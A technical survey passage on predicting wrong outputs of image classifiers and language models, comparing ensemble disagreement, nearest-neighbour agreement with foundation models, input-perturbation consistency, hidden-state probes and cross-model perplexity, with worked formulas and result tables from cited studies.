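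With two classes and equally accurate networks, disagreement equals the error rate only if the networks share exactly half their errors, as in the middle row. The operator then gets the correct error rate, 10%, but the flagged images include only half of the first network's errors. With more classes, the shared fraction need not be exactly half, because two networks can both be wrong about an image and still disagree.

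*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two random training runs disagree at the same rate as one random run is wrong, if the ensemble of possible runs is calibrated. Calibration means that among the images that a share q of runs would label "cat" and the rest "dog", a share q really show cats. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). The image shows a cat and a random run predicts "dog" with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so the run is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q) too. For q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

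The equality holds for the group as a whole. Nine in ten of these images show cats and one in ten shows a dog, but every image has the same q, so an operator can't use disagreement to find the dogs. The calibration condition also rules out the most troublesome errors, which are the ones all the runs share. If every run predicts "cat", q is 1, and a calibrated ensemble is then always right, so a shared error means that the ensemble isn't calibrated.

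Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the condition may fail when it matters most. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and Baek tested pairs of networks on pictures in a different style from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. Disagreement was close to the error rate for many but not all combinations of styles. Jiang and Baek also do not explain why a single pair of networks is enough, since the theorem is about the average over all possible runs.

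### Whether ensembles rank errors better

An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single member, and this alone improves AURC and AUGRC. Suppose a classifier's accuracy rises from 83.8% to 85.3% while its error AUROC stays at 0.80. AUGRC, which can be calculated from accuracy and AUROC, then falls from 0.040 to 0.036, an 11% improvement due entirely to the higher accuracy.

Those two accuracies come from *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, in which Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker compared nine scores on six medical datasets. Besides softmax confidence, they tested DOCTOR, the Trust Score, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs per image, and ensembles of three networks. The other three were SWAG and the Laplace approximation, which estimate a range of plausible network weights, and DUQ, which replaces softmax with distances to class centroids. They trained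 each kind of classifier five times, using ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Measure of classifier performance | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT slices (11 classes) | accuracy | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Colon tissue (9 classes) | accuracy | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| Kidney cells (8 classes) | accuracy | 0.663 | 0.682 |
| Breast ultrasound (3 classes) | accuracy | 0.740 | 0.742 |
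| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (2 classes) | AUROC of the diagnosis | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Diabetic eye disease (2 classes) | AUROC of the diagnosis | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The ensemble was the better classifier on all six datasets. To keep this from favouring it, Bernhardt and colleagues judged the error scores by error AUROC and by the share of errors missed when 20% of correct predictions are wrongly flagged. By these measures, neither the ensemble nor any other method consistently beat softmax confidence. They got the same result when they repeated the comparison for the methods that need less compute and for ensembles with two other network designs.

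The error AUROCs were above 0.75 on every dataset, but the share of errors missed was still very high on most. The breast ultrasound result is the least certain, because its test set has only about 156 images and a single network gets about 41 of them wrong. Even error AUROC may put ensembles at a disadvantage, because if averaging mainly corrects mistakes that vary between runs, the shared mistakes that remain may be harder to detect.

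In other experiments, ensembles did improve ranking. Malinin and colleagues measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100 for perfect ranking and 0 for random ranking, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Their 100-network ensembles raised it from 84.6 to 86.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 70.8 to 73.8 on Tiny ImageNet, gains similar to the one on CIFAR-100. They then trained single networks to imitate the ensemble's average output. On CIFAR-10, such a network kept 1.3 of the ensemble's 1.8-point gain in accuracy, but only 0.2 of its 2.2-point gain in rejection ratio. That 0.2-point gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but the results still suggest that a network can learn much of an ensemble's accuracy without learning to rank as well.

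Rabanser and Papernot tested how much each method's ranking of errors could be improved. They trained an extra output on top of each classifier to rank errors better than the classifier's own confidence did. On CIFAR-10, the extra output barely improved the ranking for any method. An ensemble of five networks was the only method with consistently small gains across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, which implies that its confidence already ranked errors well. *ASPEST* (2023) states that ensembles have both higher accuracy and better-calibrated confidence.

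Results from 2026 mostly show small differences between methods. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with MoDEX, a single network built to act like a group of experts. The ensemble had an AUPRC of 99.32% and an accuracy of 92.55%, against 99.18% and 92.46% for MoDEX. AUPRCs this high only make sense if correct predictions are the positive class, in which case chance is already about 92.5%. Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on top of one fixed network, which takes much less compute than training five networks. Averaging them raised error AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854, probably because all five used the same feature vectors and so disagreed little. For language models that judge the stance of a text, *B-CARE* reports a mean error AUROC of 0.656 for disagreement between models and 0.719 for softmax confidence.

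Disagreement may be better at showing that a whole image has degraded. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outline brain tumours on 271 artificially damaged scans. Under severe blur, disagreement between three networks rose by about 31%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. But the AUROC for finding wrongly labelled points within the scans fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86. A hospital could therefore use rising disagreement as a sign that its scans have become harder to read, though the rise may not help it find the wrong parts of an outline.

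### Training networks to disagree

If a second network shares too many of the classifier's mistakes, one remedy is to train it to disagree on inputs the classifier probably gets wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, do this in rounds.

1. Train five networks on the classifier's training data and run them on the unlabelled inputs.
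2. Flag each input for which the networks' majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction, and use the vote as a provisional label.
3. Train the networks further on the original data and, with a tenth of the weight, on the flagged inputs with their provisional labels.
4. Vote again, and repeat for five rounds.

The provisional labels can be wrong as long as they keep the networks disagreeing with the classifier on inputs already flagged, so that later rounds can find more errors. The method works if the networks also agree with the classifier where it is right and, on the errors not yet flagged, either give the right answer or disagree with one another. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and if all five networks make the same mistake as the classifier, voting will not detect it.

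The results below use F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that the classifier got wrong with the share of its errors that were flagged (1 is perfect). One version of the method uses networks with different starting weights. The other also trains the networks to give the test inputs and the training inputs similar feature vectors.

| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Trust Score | Different starting weights | Matched feature vectors |
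|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another source | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.698 | 0.881 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

The image gains are large, but F1 depends on each method's threshold as well as its ranking, so the gains don't show how much better the ranking is. The matched version adapts to the new data, which the original classifier never did. Where the adapted networks become more accurate than the classifier, an operator might do better using their predictions. Chen and colleagues' method needs a whole batch of test inputs before training begins, so it doesn't suit a system that has to judge each input as it arrives.

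### Comparing neighbours instead of outputs

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, and their feature vectors might reveal this. But subtracting one network's feature vector from another's is meaningless. The vectors may differ in length, and even when they don't, the fifth number in one has no particular connection with the fifth number in the other. Suppose a network's feature vectors are h and its last layer has weights W. If Q is any rotation, a second network with feature vectors Qh and weights WQᵀ gives exactly the same logits:

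(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

The two networks agree on every input, although their feature vectors may be far apart. Park, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Representation Reliability and Its Impact on Downstream Tasks*. For any amount, however large, there are networks whose feature vectors for an input differ by at least that amount while the predictions built on them are identical.

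Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so an image keeps the same nearest neighbours. Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, use this to compare a classifier with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. They list the k training images nearest to the new image in the classifier's feature space, then find where those images rank among the foundation model's neighbours. The agreement score is

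A(x) = Σᵢ 1/log(rᵢ + 1) / Σᵢ 1/log(i + 1), with i from 1 to k

where rᵢ are the ranks of the k images in the foundation model's list. If k is 3 and the classifier's three neighbours rank first, second and seventh for the foundation model, the agreement is 0.92. If they rank 10th, 50th and 200th, it is 0.28. This step uses no labels.

Deng and colleagues then divide the classifier's logits by a temperature, t + t′A(x), that depends on the agreement. They fit t and t′ on labelled validation images. An image's softmax confidence can then fall if the two models place it among different neighbours. The next table gives error AUROC. The first foundation model is CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, and the second is a vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet.

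| Classifier and test images | Softmax confidence | Ordinary temperature scaling | Agreement with CLIP | Agreement with both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.890 | 0.928 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-50, dishes of food | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
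| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 |

The gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is among the largest for any method that leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. On ImageNet, agreement gave no improvement for ResNet-50, and more than half of the gain for ViT-B/16 came from ordinary temperature scaling.

The benefit seems to depend on how well the foundation model already handles the task. Across many foundation models, the error AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a correlation of about 0.9 with the model's nearest-neighbour classification accuracy. It might therefore work as well to check whether the classifier's prediction matches the label suggested by the foundation model's nearest neighbours, but the main comparison by Deng and colleagues does not include this simpler check. Their gains also come from a second, stronger network, so they are not evidence that the classifier's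 own feature vector contains unused information about errors.

Foundation models with the same training data gave similar agreement scores even when their designs differed. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend combining models with different training data. This makes sense because networks trained on the same images are likely to make the same errors.

Park and colleagues trained ten networks without class labels, from different starting weights, and compared them without using a classifier. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the two networks' lists of an image's nearest neighbours. The overlap is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten with six images in common have an overlap of 6/14 = 0.43. They also prove that if all the networks place a new image near the same reference image, and classifiers built on them get that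 reference image right, then those classifiers' predictions for the new image can't differ much. But the predictions could all be wrong, for example if the new image is a dog that every network places beside the same cat.

In their experiments, this overlap predicted how well a feature vector would serve many tasks, such as telling each pair of CIFAR-10 classes apart. It was a more consistent predictor than distance to the training data, whose correlation with performance sometimes had the wrong sign. The overlap predicts something different from an error score, because a feature vector that works well on average can still lead to a mistake in the one task an operator cares about.

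### Altering the input

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh carried out the most thorough test of perturbation methods, which run one network on several slightly altered versions of an image. They made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur, and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of changes that leave the prediction the same, and confidence deviation is the average change in softmax confidence. The consistency score combines them:

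consistency = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

An image that keeps its predicted label in five of six versions, with confidence changing by 0.06 on average, has a consistency score of ½ × 0.83 + ½ × 0.94 = 0.89. A lower score makes the prediction more suspect.

The idea is that a fragile prediction is probably wrong. Kalita and Singh prove that fragility is closely tied to the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Call the predicted class a and let the change to the image add Δₖ to the logit of each class k. If another class b overtakes a, then

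z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a

Rearranging gives z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. The margin is at most z_a − z_b, because b can't start higher than the runner-up. The right-hand side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, and the sum of two such numbers is never more than √2 times the length of the vector they form. Therefore

margin ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With a margin of 3, the label can flip only if the logits move a Euclidean distance of at least 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. The smallest such move lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises its rival by 1.5.

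Whether a label flips thus depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how the logits move. Consistency can add information only if, among images with the same logits, those classified wrongly respond differently to the changes from those classified correctly. The proof doesn't establish whether they do, so Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and tested whether the size of the movement could pick out the errors within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, almost chance. Adding this movement and label stability to a model that already had the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

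The consistency score accordingly did worse than softmax confidence on unaltered test images for every kind of network.

| Networks | Softmax confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional, with new last layers | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers, with new last layers | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Convolutional, trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

The gap in the first row is 0.057, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. Computing the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long as computing softmax confidence. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

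Averaging confidence over altered versions of an input worked better than counting disagreements among them. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence. In a separate group of 13 networks, it only tied with softmax confidence. Averaged confidence also did better than measures of disagreement in ensembles. Averaging can correct a poor estimate of the class probabilities, while counting changes in the predicted class mostly repeats information already in the margin.

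### Where consistency helped

Consistency added information when something had distorted the original output. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On already blurred images, consistency was about 0.04 worse than the margin, and over all 19 kinds of corruption it was slightly worse than softmax confidence.

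An operator would therefore have to know that noise is the problem. Kalita and Singh tried to avoid this by training a model to combine consistency with confidence. The combination gained about 0.13 on noisy images when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption. It gained 0.009 when trained only on clean images, and 0.002 when trained on every family of corruption except noise.

The advantage was clearest on adversarial attacks, for which Kalita and Singh altered each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, choosing the changes that would most mislead the network. Softmax confidence was worse than guessing at separating attacked from clean images, with an AUROC of 0.37. Consistency reached 0.83, and the distance the feature vector moved when the image changed did best, at 0.91. Here the internal representation does contain information that the output doesn't show, though the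 test was for attacked images and not for ordinary errors.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to evade it. When Kalita and Singh designed attacks that would also stay stable under the six changes, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 at a limit of 4 brightness levels. But only 6% of those attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

The method's main weakness is wrong predictions that stay the same when the input is altered. On retinal scans, the networks with new last layers were 57 to 66% accurate, but their predictions stayed the same under 91 to 94% of the changes. One cause was that drusen, a retinal condition, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. A ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions. Correcting the logits for the different class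 frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

### What each method costs

The table gives the settings used in the experiments above. The passes include the one that produces the original prediction.

| Method | Networks trained, including the classifier | Forward passes per input | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | none |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | none |
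| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 for the averaged score | a network with dropout |
| Agreement with one or two foundation models | 1 | 2 or 3 | neighbour search, labelled validation images |
| Neighbour overlap between ten networks | 10 | 10 | neighbour search |
| Self-training ensemble | 6, plus 25 short further training runs | 26 | a batch of unlabelled test inputs |
| Consistency under six changes | 1 | 7 | none |

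Counting passes understates how much computation some of these methods need, because a foundation model can be much larger than the classifier it checks. An ensemble also makes predictions more accurate, so its extra computation can be worthwhile even where the ranking of errors stays the same. Consistency checks leave the predictions unchanged, and on clean images they rank errors worse than the first pass alone.

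## Hidden states of language models as predictors of wrong answers

The classifiers discussed so far choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each step is also a classification, with tens of thousands of possible tokens as the classes. Softmax gives each possible token a probability, as it does for each label in an image classifier. But an answer may take hundreds of steps, and no single token's probability measures how likely the whole answer is to be right.

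### What counts as an error, and where to read

In a multiple-choice test, an error is a wrong letter. Other kinds of answers need a check, such as a reference answer for a trivia question or a set of tests for a program, and the check can be wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its stored labels mark some correct answers as wrong, along with every answer that the grading program could not parse. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to predict bad formatting.

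Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Researchers avoid this by always taking the most probable token, or by grading the most common of several answers.

For a one-token answer, the counterpart of softmax confidence is the probability of that token. For an answer of T tokens, a common replacement is perplexity:

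perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote at step t. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a perplexity of 1.2, while 0.5 and 0.02 give 10. Another replacement is the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the answer. Both measures also rise when the model spreads probability over several wordings of the same answer. Researchers can instead ask the model whether its answer is right and use the probability it assigns to "Yes", or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

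Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token, so a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token answer. Probes differ in which of these they use. Some use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses the first token of the answer, and Yeats and colleagues use the last token of a finished tool call. An early reading lets an operator send a question elsewhere before the model generates a full answer, but it can't reflect a mistake that the model makes later in its working.

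### A probe that reads only the question

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to see whether a linear probe can predict a wrong answer from the question alone.

1. Give the model a question and record the hidden state h at the question's last token.
2. Let the model answer, and compare the answer with the reference.
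3. Average the hidden states of the questions it got right (μ_right) and of those it got wrong (μ_wrong).
4. Score a new question by its position along the line that joins the two averages.

With w = μ_right − μ_wrong and m as the midpoint between the averages, the error score is

s(h) = −(h − m)ᵀ w / ‖w‖

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A question with h = (2, 0) scores 1.1, which puts it on the side of the wrong answers. Many other studies use logistic regression, which adjusts w to fit the labels instead of taking it from the averages.

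Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a logistic regression on the question's embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The table gives error AUROC averaged over the six models.

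| Test questions | Probe | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, although the embedding contains nothing specific to the model being judged. On the other knowledge datasets, the probe was usually better. This suggests that the probe relied less than the embedding classifier on features of TriviaQA questions and more on features that other questions share.

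The probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that it doesn't carry over to arithmetic reasoning. It failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on every dataset, so the hidden states contain some information about errors on GSM8K, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another.

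The probe needs few labelled questions. About 160 gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", which counted as wrong, and the probe rated these questions among the most likely to be answered wrongly. An operator could find those errors without the probe. The baselines also left out the probabilities of the answer tokens, which are the counterpart of softmax confidence, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the probe adds anything to them.

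### When the model reasons before it answers

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects probes applied to the hidden state before the reasoning starts. The researchers took the hidden state at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the model's reply, and chose the token and layer on validation data. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has three reasoning settings. For each problem they took the most common of five answers, then averaged error AUROC over three sets of mathematics problems.

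| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned for longer. A small neural network reached 0.76, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present at the high reasoning setting but a linear probe can no longer extract it.

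That gap may be mostly chance. One of the three test sets, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, and at the high setting the model solved 93.3% of them. The 28 right answers and two errors form 56 pairs. If one probe ranked 20 more of these pairs correctly than the other, that alone would produce the whole difference between 0.64 and 0.76.

A larger test showed the same decline but no recovery. The probes predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on each of 2,975 problems from another competition. The linear probe's rank correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one, and the nonlinear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. More reasoning also changes which errors remain. Once a model can solve problems it used to fail, its remaining errors may be slips that are harder to predict from the question.

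Simple baselines sometimes matched the probes. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a single answer per problem, question length had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. On programming problems, a classifier based on the question's words did slightly better than the linear probe for one model (0.83 against 0.81) but worse for most others.

### Wrong tool calls

Language models increasingly call software tools, and some wrong calls run without any warning. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and the model requests it for London, the call is valid but the result is useless. Ordinary software can more easily catch type errors and missing arguments.

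Yeats and colleagues trained a logistic regression at every fifth layer of 18 models to predict errors from the hidden state at the end of each call. For most of the models they analysed, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it was highest in the middle and later layers. It averaged about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The models' accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it had almost no correlation with AUROC among the nine smaller models.

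Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as wrong types and invented tool names. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models. They take this as evidence that the probes detect incorrect calls in general. But a probe that recognised difficult tasks would also do well if different kinds of error occur on the same tasks. The dataset mixes Python, Java and JavaScript, so a probe could also do well by recognising a language in which the model errs more often. The test sets contained few errors, and the main results compare probes with one another, not with the probabilities of the tokens in the call.

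### Following the hidden state through the layers

Probes need labelled answers, which have to come from somewhere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs none. They average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a chain of vectors from h₀ at the input to h_L at the last layer. They then measure how long the path is and how much it turns:

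C = (1/L) Σₗ ( ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖ − angle(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / angle(h₀, h_L) )

A lower C suggests that the answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model has two layers, and the chain starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). If it goes straight through (0.5, 0.5), each step covers half the distance and half the angle, so C is 0. If it goes through (1, 1) instead, each step covers half the angle but 71% of the direct distance, so C rises to 0.21. In the first four datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, right answers tended to have longer paths relative to the direct distance and smaller changes in angle.

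A second version treats each step as a two-dimensional vector whose length is the distance and whose direction is the change of angle, and uses the length of the average vector. The table gives AUROC averaged over seven models.

| Kind of question | Largest token probability | Entropy | Path score C | Arrow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
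| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Both versions did better on average than the output probabilities, and none of the three methods used labels. Most of the AUROCs are still low, and one serious failure doesn't show in the averages. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, C had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing, while the arrow version had 0.77. An operator without labels could not detect this failure. Wang and colleagues recommend the arrow version as more stable.

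The number of distinct neurons that activate while a model writes is another signal that needs no labels. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* found that substantially fewer activate when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, also compare layers, but they do train a predictor on labelled answers. They apply softmax to each layer's hidden state, as if its numbers were logits. For every pair of layers i and j, they then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

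D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = Σₖ pᵢₖ log(pᵢₖ / pⱼₖ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on direction, so each pair of layers gives two numbers. Between the distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), for example, it is 0.082 in one direction and 0.087 in the other. A model with 32 layers gives a 32 × 32 table, and a set of small decision trees learns to predict errors from it. The table has 1,024 entries, compared with 4,096 in a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. The entries of a hidden state don't stand for classes, so treating them as probabilities is only a convenient way to compare layers.

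Across three models, the method's AUPRC was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary probes when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 1.0 to 2.9 points higher when they came from different datasets. Compressing the hidden states therefore seems to discard details that are useful only within one dataset. The LogitDynamics method for images showed a similar advantage on new datasets. Badash and colleagues compared their method mainly with probes. They left out entropy and margin because they considered them brittle and because these measures don't use internal signals. Their results therefore don't show whether using the layers predicts errors better than using the output alone.

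### A second model's surprise

A second language model can score an answer without generating one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then compute the answer's perplexity from the second model's probabilities. If the first model writes with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that favors "1941" gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high. This takes one pass through the second model and no labels. Averaging the second model's entropy over the same tokens gives a related score, cross-model entropy.

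On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy and 0.61 for its own perplexity. Among the pairs Gorbett and Jana highlight, the largest difference was for answers by OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's own entropy was at chance (0.50), while the perplexity of its answers under Qwen-7B reached 0.90. When Gorbett and Jana kept only pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, the mean for cross-model perplexity on MMLU was 0.75. The next table uses these pairs. TriviaQA appears twice because the models answered it both with and without a supporting text.

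| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model asked whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Spread of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

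Having the second model answer the question and checking whether the two answers match did better than either cross-model score on all four tests. This takes more compute when answers are long, because the second model has to generate its own. Cross-model perplexity performed best on the multiple-choice test, but it saves little compute there because each answer is only one letter.

In every pair, the model that checked the answers was at least as accurate as the one that gave them. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen-7B, which was right 90% of the time, checked the answers of a small Llama model that was right 37% of the time. An operator with access to both would do better to use Qwen's answers. Cross-model perplexity is more useful when the models are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when running the stronger model on every question would cost too much.

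Cross-model disagreement fails when both models lack the same knowledge. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B scored within one percentage point of each other on TriviaQA with text, where cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 and Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. As with ensembles of image classifiers, disagreement can't reveal an error that both models make. But it can help when one model keeps giving the same answer, so that sampling it again can't reveal an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* found that other models disagree with such answers more often when they are wrong.

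These AUROCs and those for the path through the layers were measured with different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better on MMLU. Cross-model perplexity also uses information from another model's training, so it is not evidence about what the first model's hidden states contain.

### Probes and output probabilities with the same labels

As with the image networks, a fair test of a trained probe compares it with a model trained on the output probabilities using the same labels. Few studies of language models include this comparison.

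Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared hidden states with output entropy as predictors of a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details, rather than of its errors. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the model's probability for the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the same labels, using only the model's next-token entropy, had an AUROC of 0.727. With 135 families, resampling did not show a clear difference between the two. The model can answer all four problems in a sensitive family correctly, so this is indirect evidence about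 predicting errors.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies a task much closer to ordinary classification. A model reads a programming problem and a proposed solution, then answers "Yes" if the solution is correct or "No" if it isn't. An error is a wrong answer, and the model's confidence is the probability it gives to the word it chose.

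They first looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They took the hidden states of two inputs, a and b, and replaced part of the first with the corresponding part of the second:

h_new = h_a + R Rᵀ (h_b − h_a)

The columns of R are a small set of directions. Training adjusts them until the model gives the verdict that belongs to b when it continues from h_new. A probe then uses only the hidden state's coordinates along these directions.

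On familiar data, this probe's AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B was 0.11 higher than the confidence score's. When the programming language changed between training and testing, it was still 0.09 higher. The advantage did not hold consistently for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the programming problems came from another benchmark. Unlike the probe, the confidence score used no labels. A model fitted to the output with labels could have learned, for example, that a "Yes" at 90% is wrong more often than a "No" at 90%. Part of the 0.11 may therefore come from the labels rather than the hidden state.

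In *LLM Microscope*, classifiers trained on hidden states did nearly as well as classifiers trained on the token probabilities that the output layer would produce from intermediate layers. The two seem to contain much the same information about errors, though token probabilities from intermediate layers are not part of the model's normal output. Together, these results show at most a modest lead for hidden states over output probabilities when classifiers on both are trained with labels, and none of them measures that lead directly on wrong answers.

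### Whether a probe reads the question or the answer

A probe can have a high AUROC without containing any information about the individual answer it scores. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine are right for the easy problem and one is right for the hard problem. A score that only identifies the hard problem gives all ten programs for that problem the same high value.

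| Comparison of one wrong and one right program | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the hard problem, right on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Both on the same problem | 18 | 9 (ties count half) |
| Wrong on the easy problem, right on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

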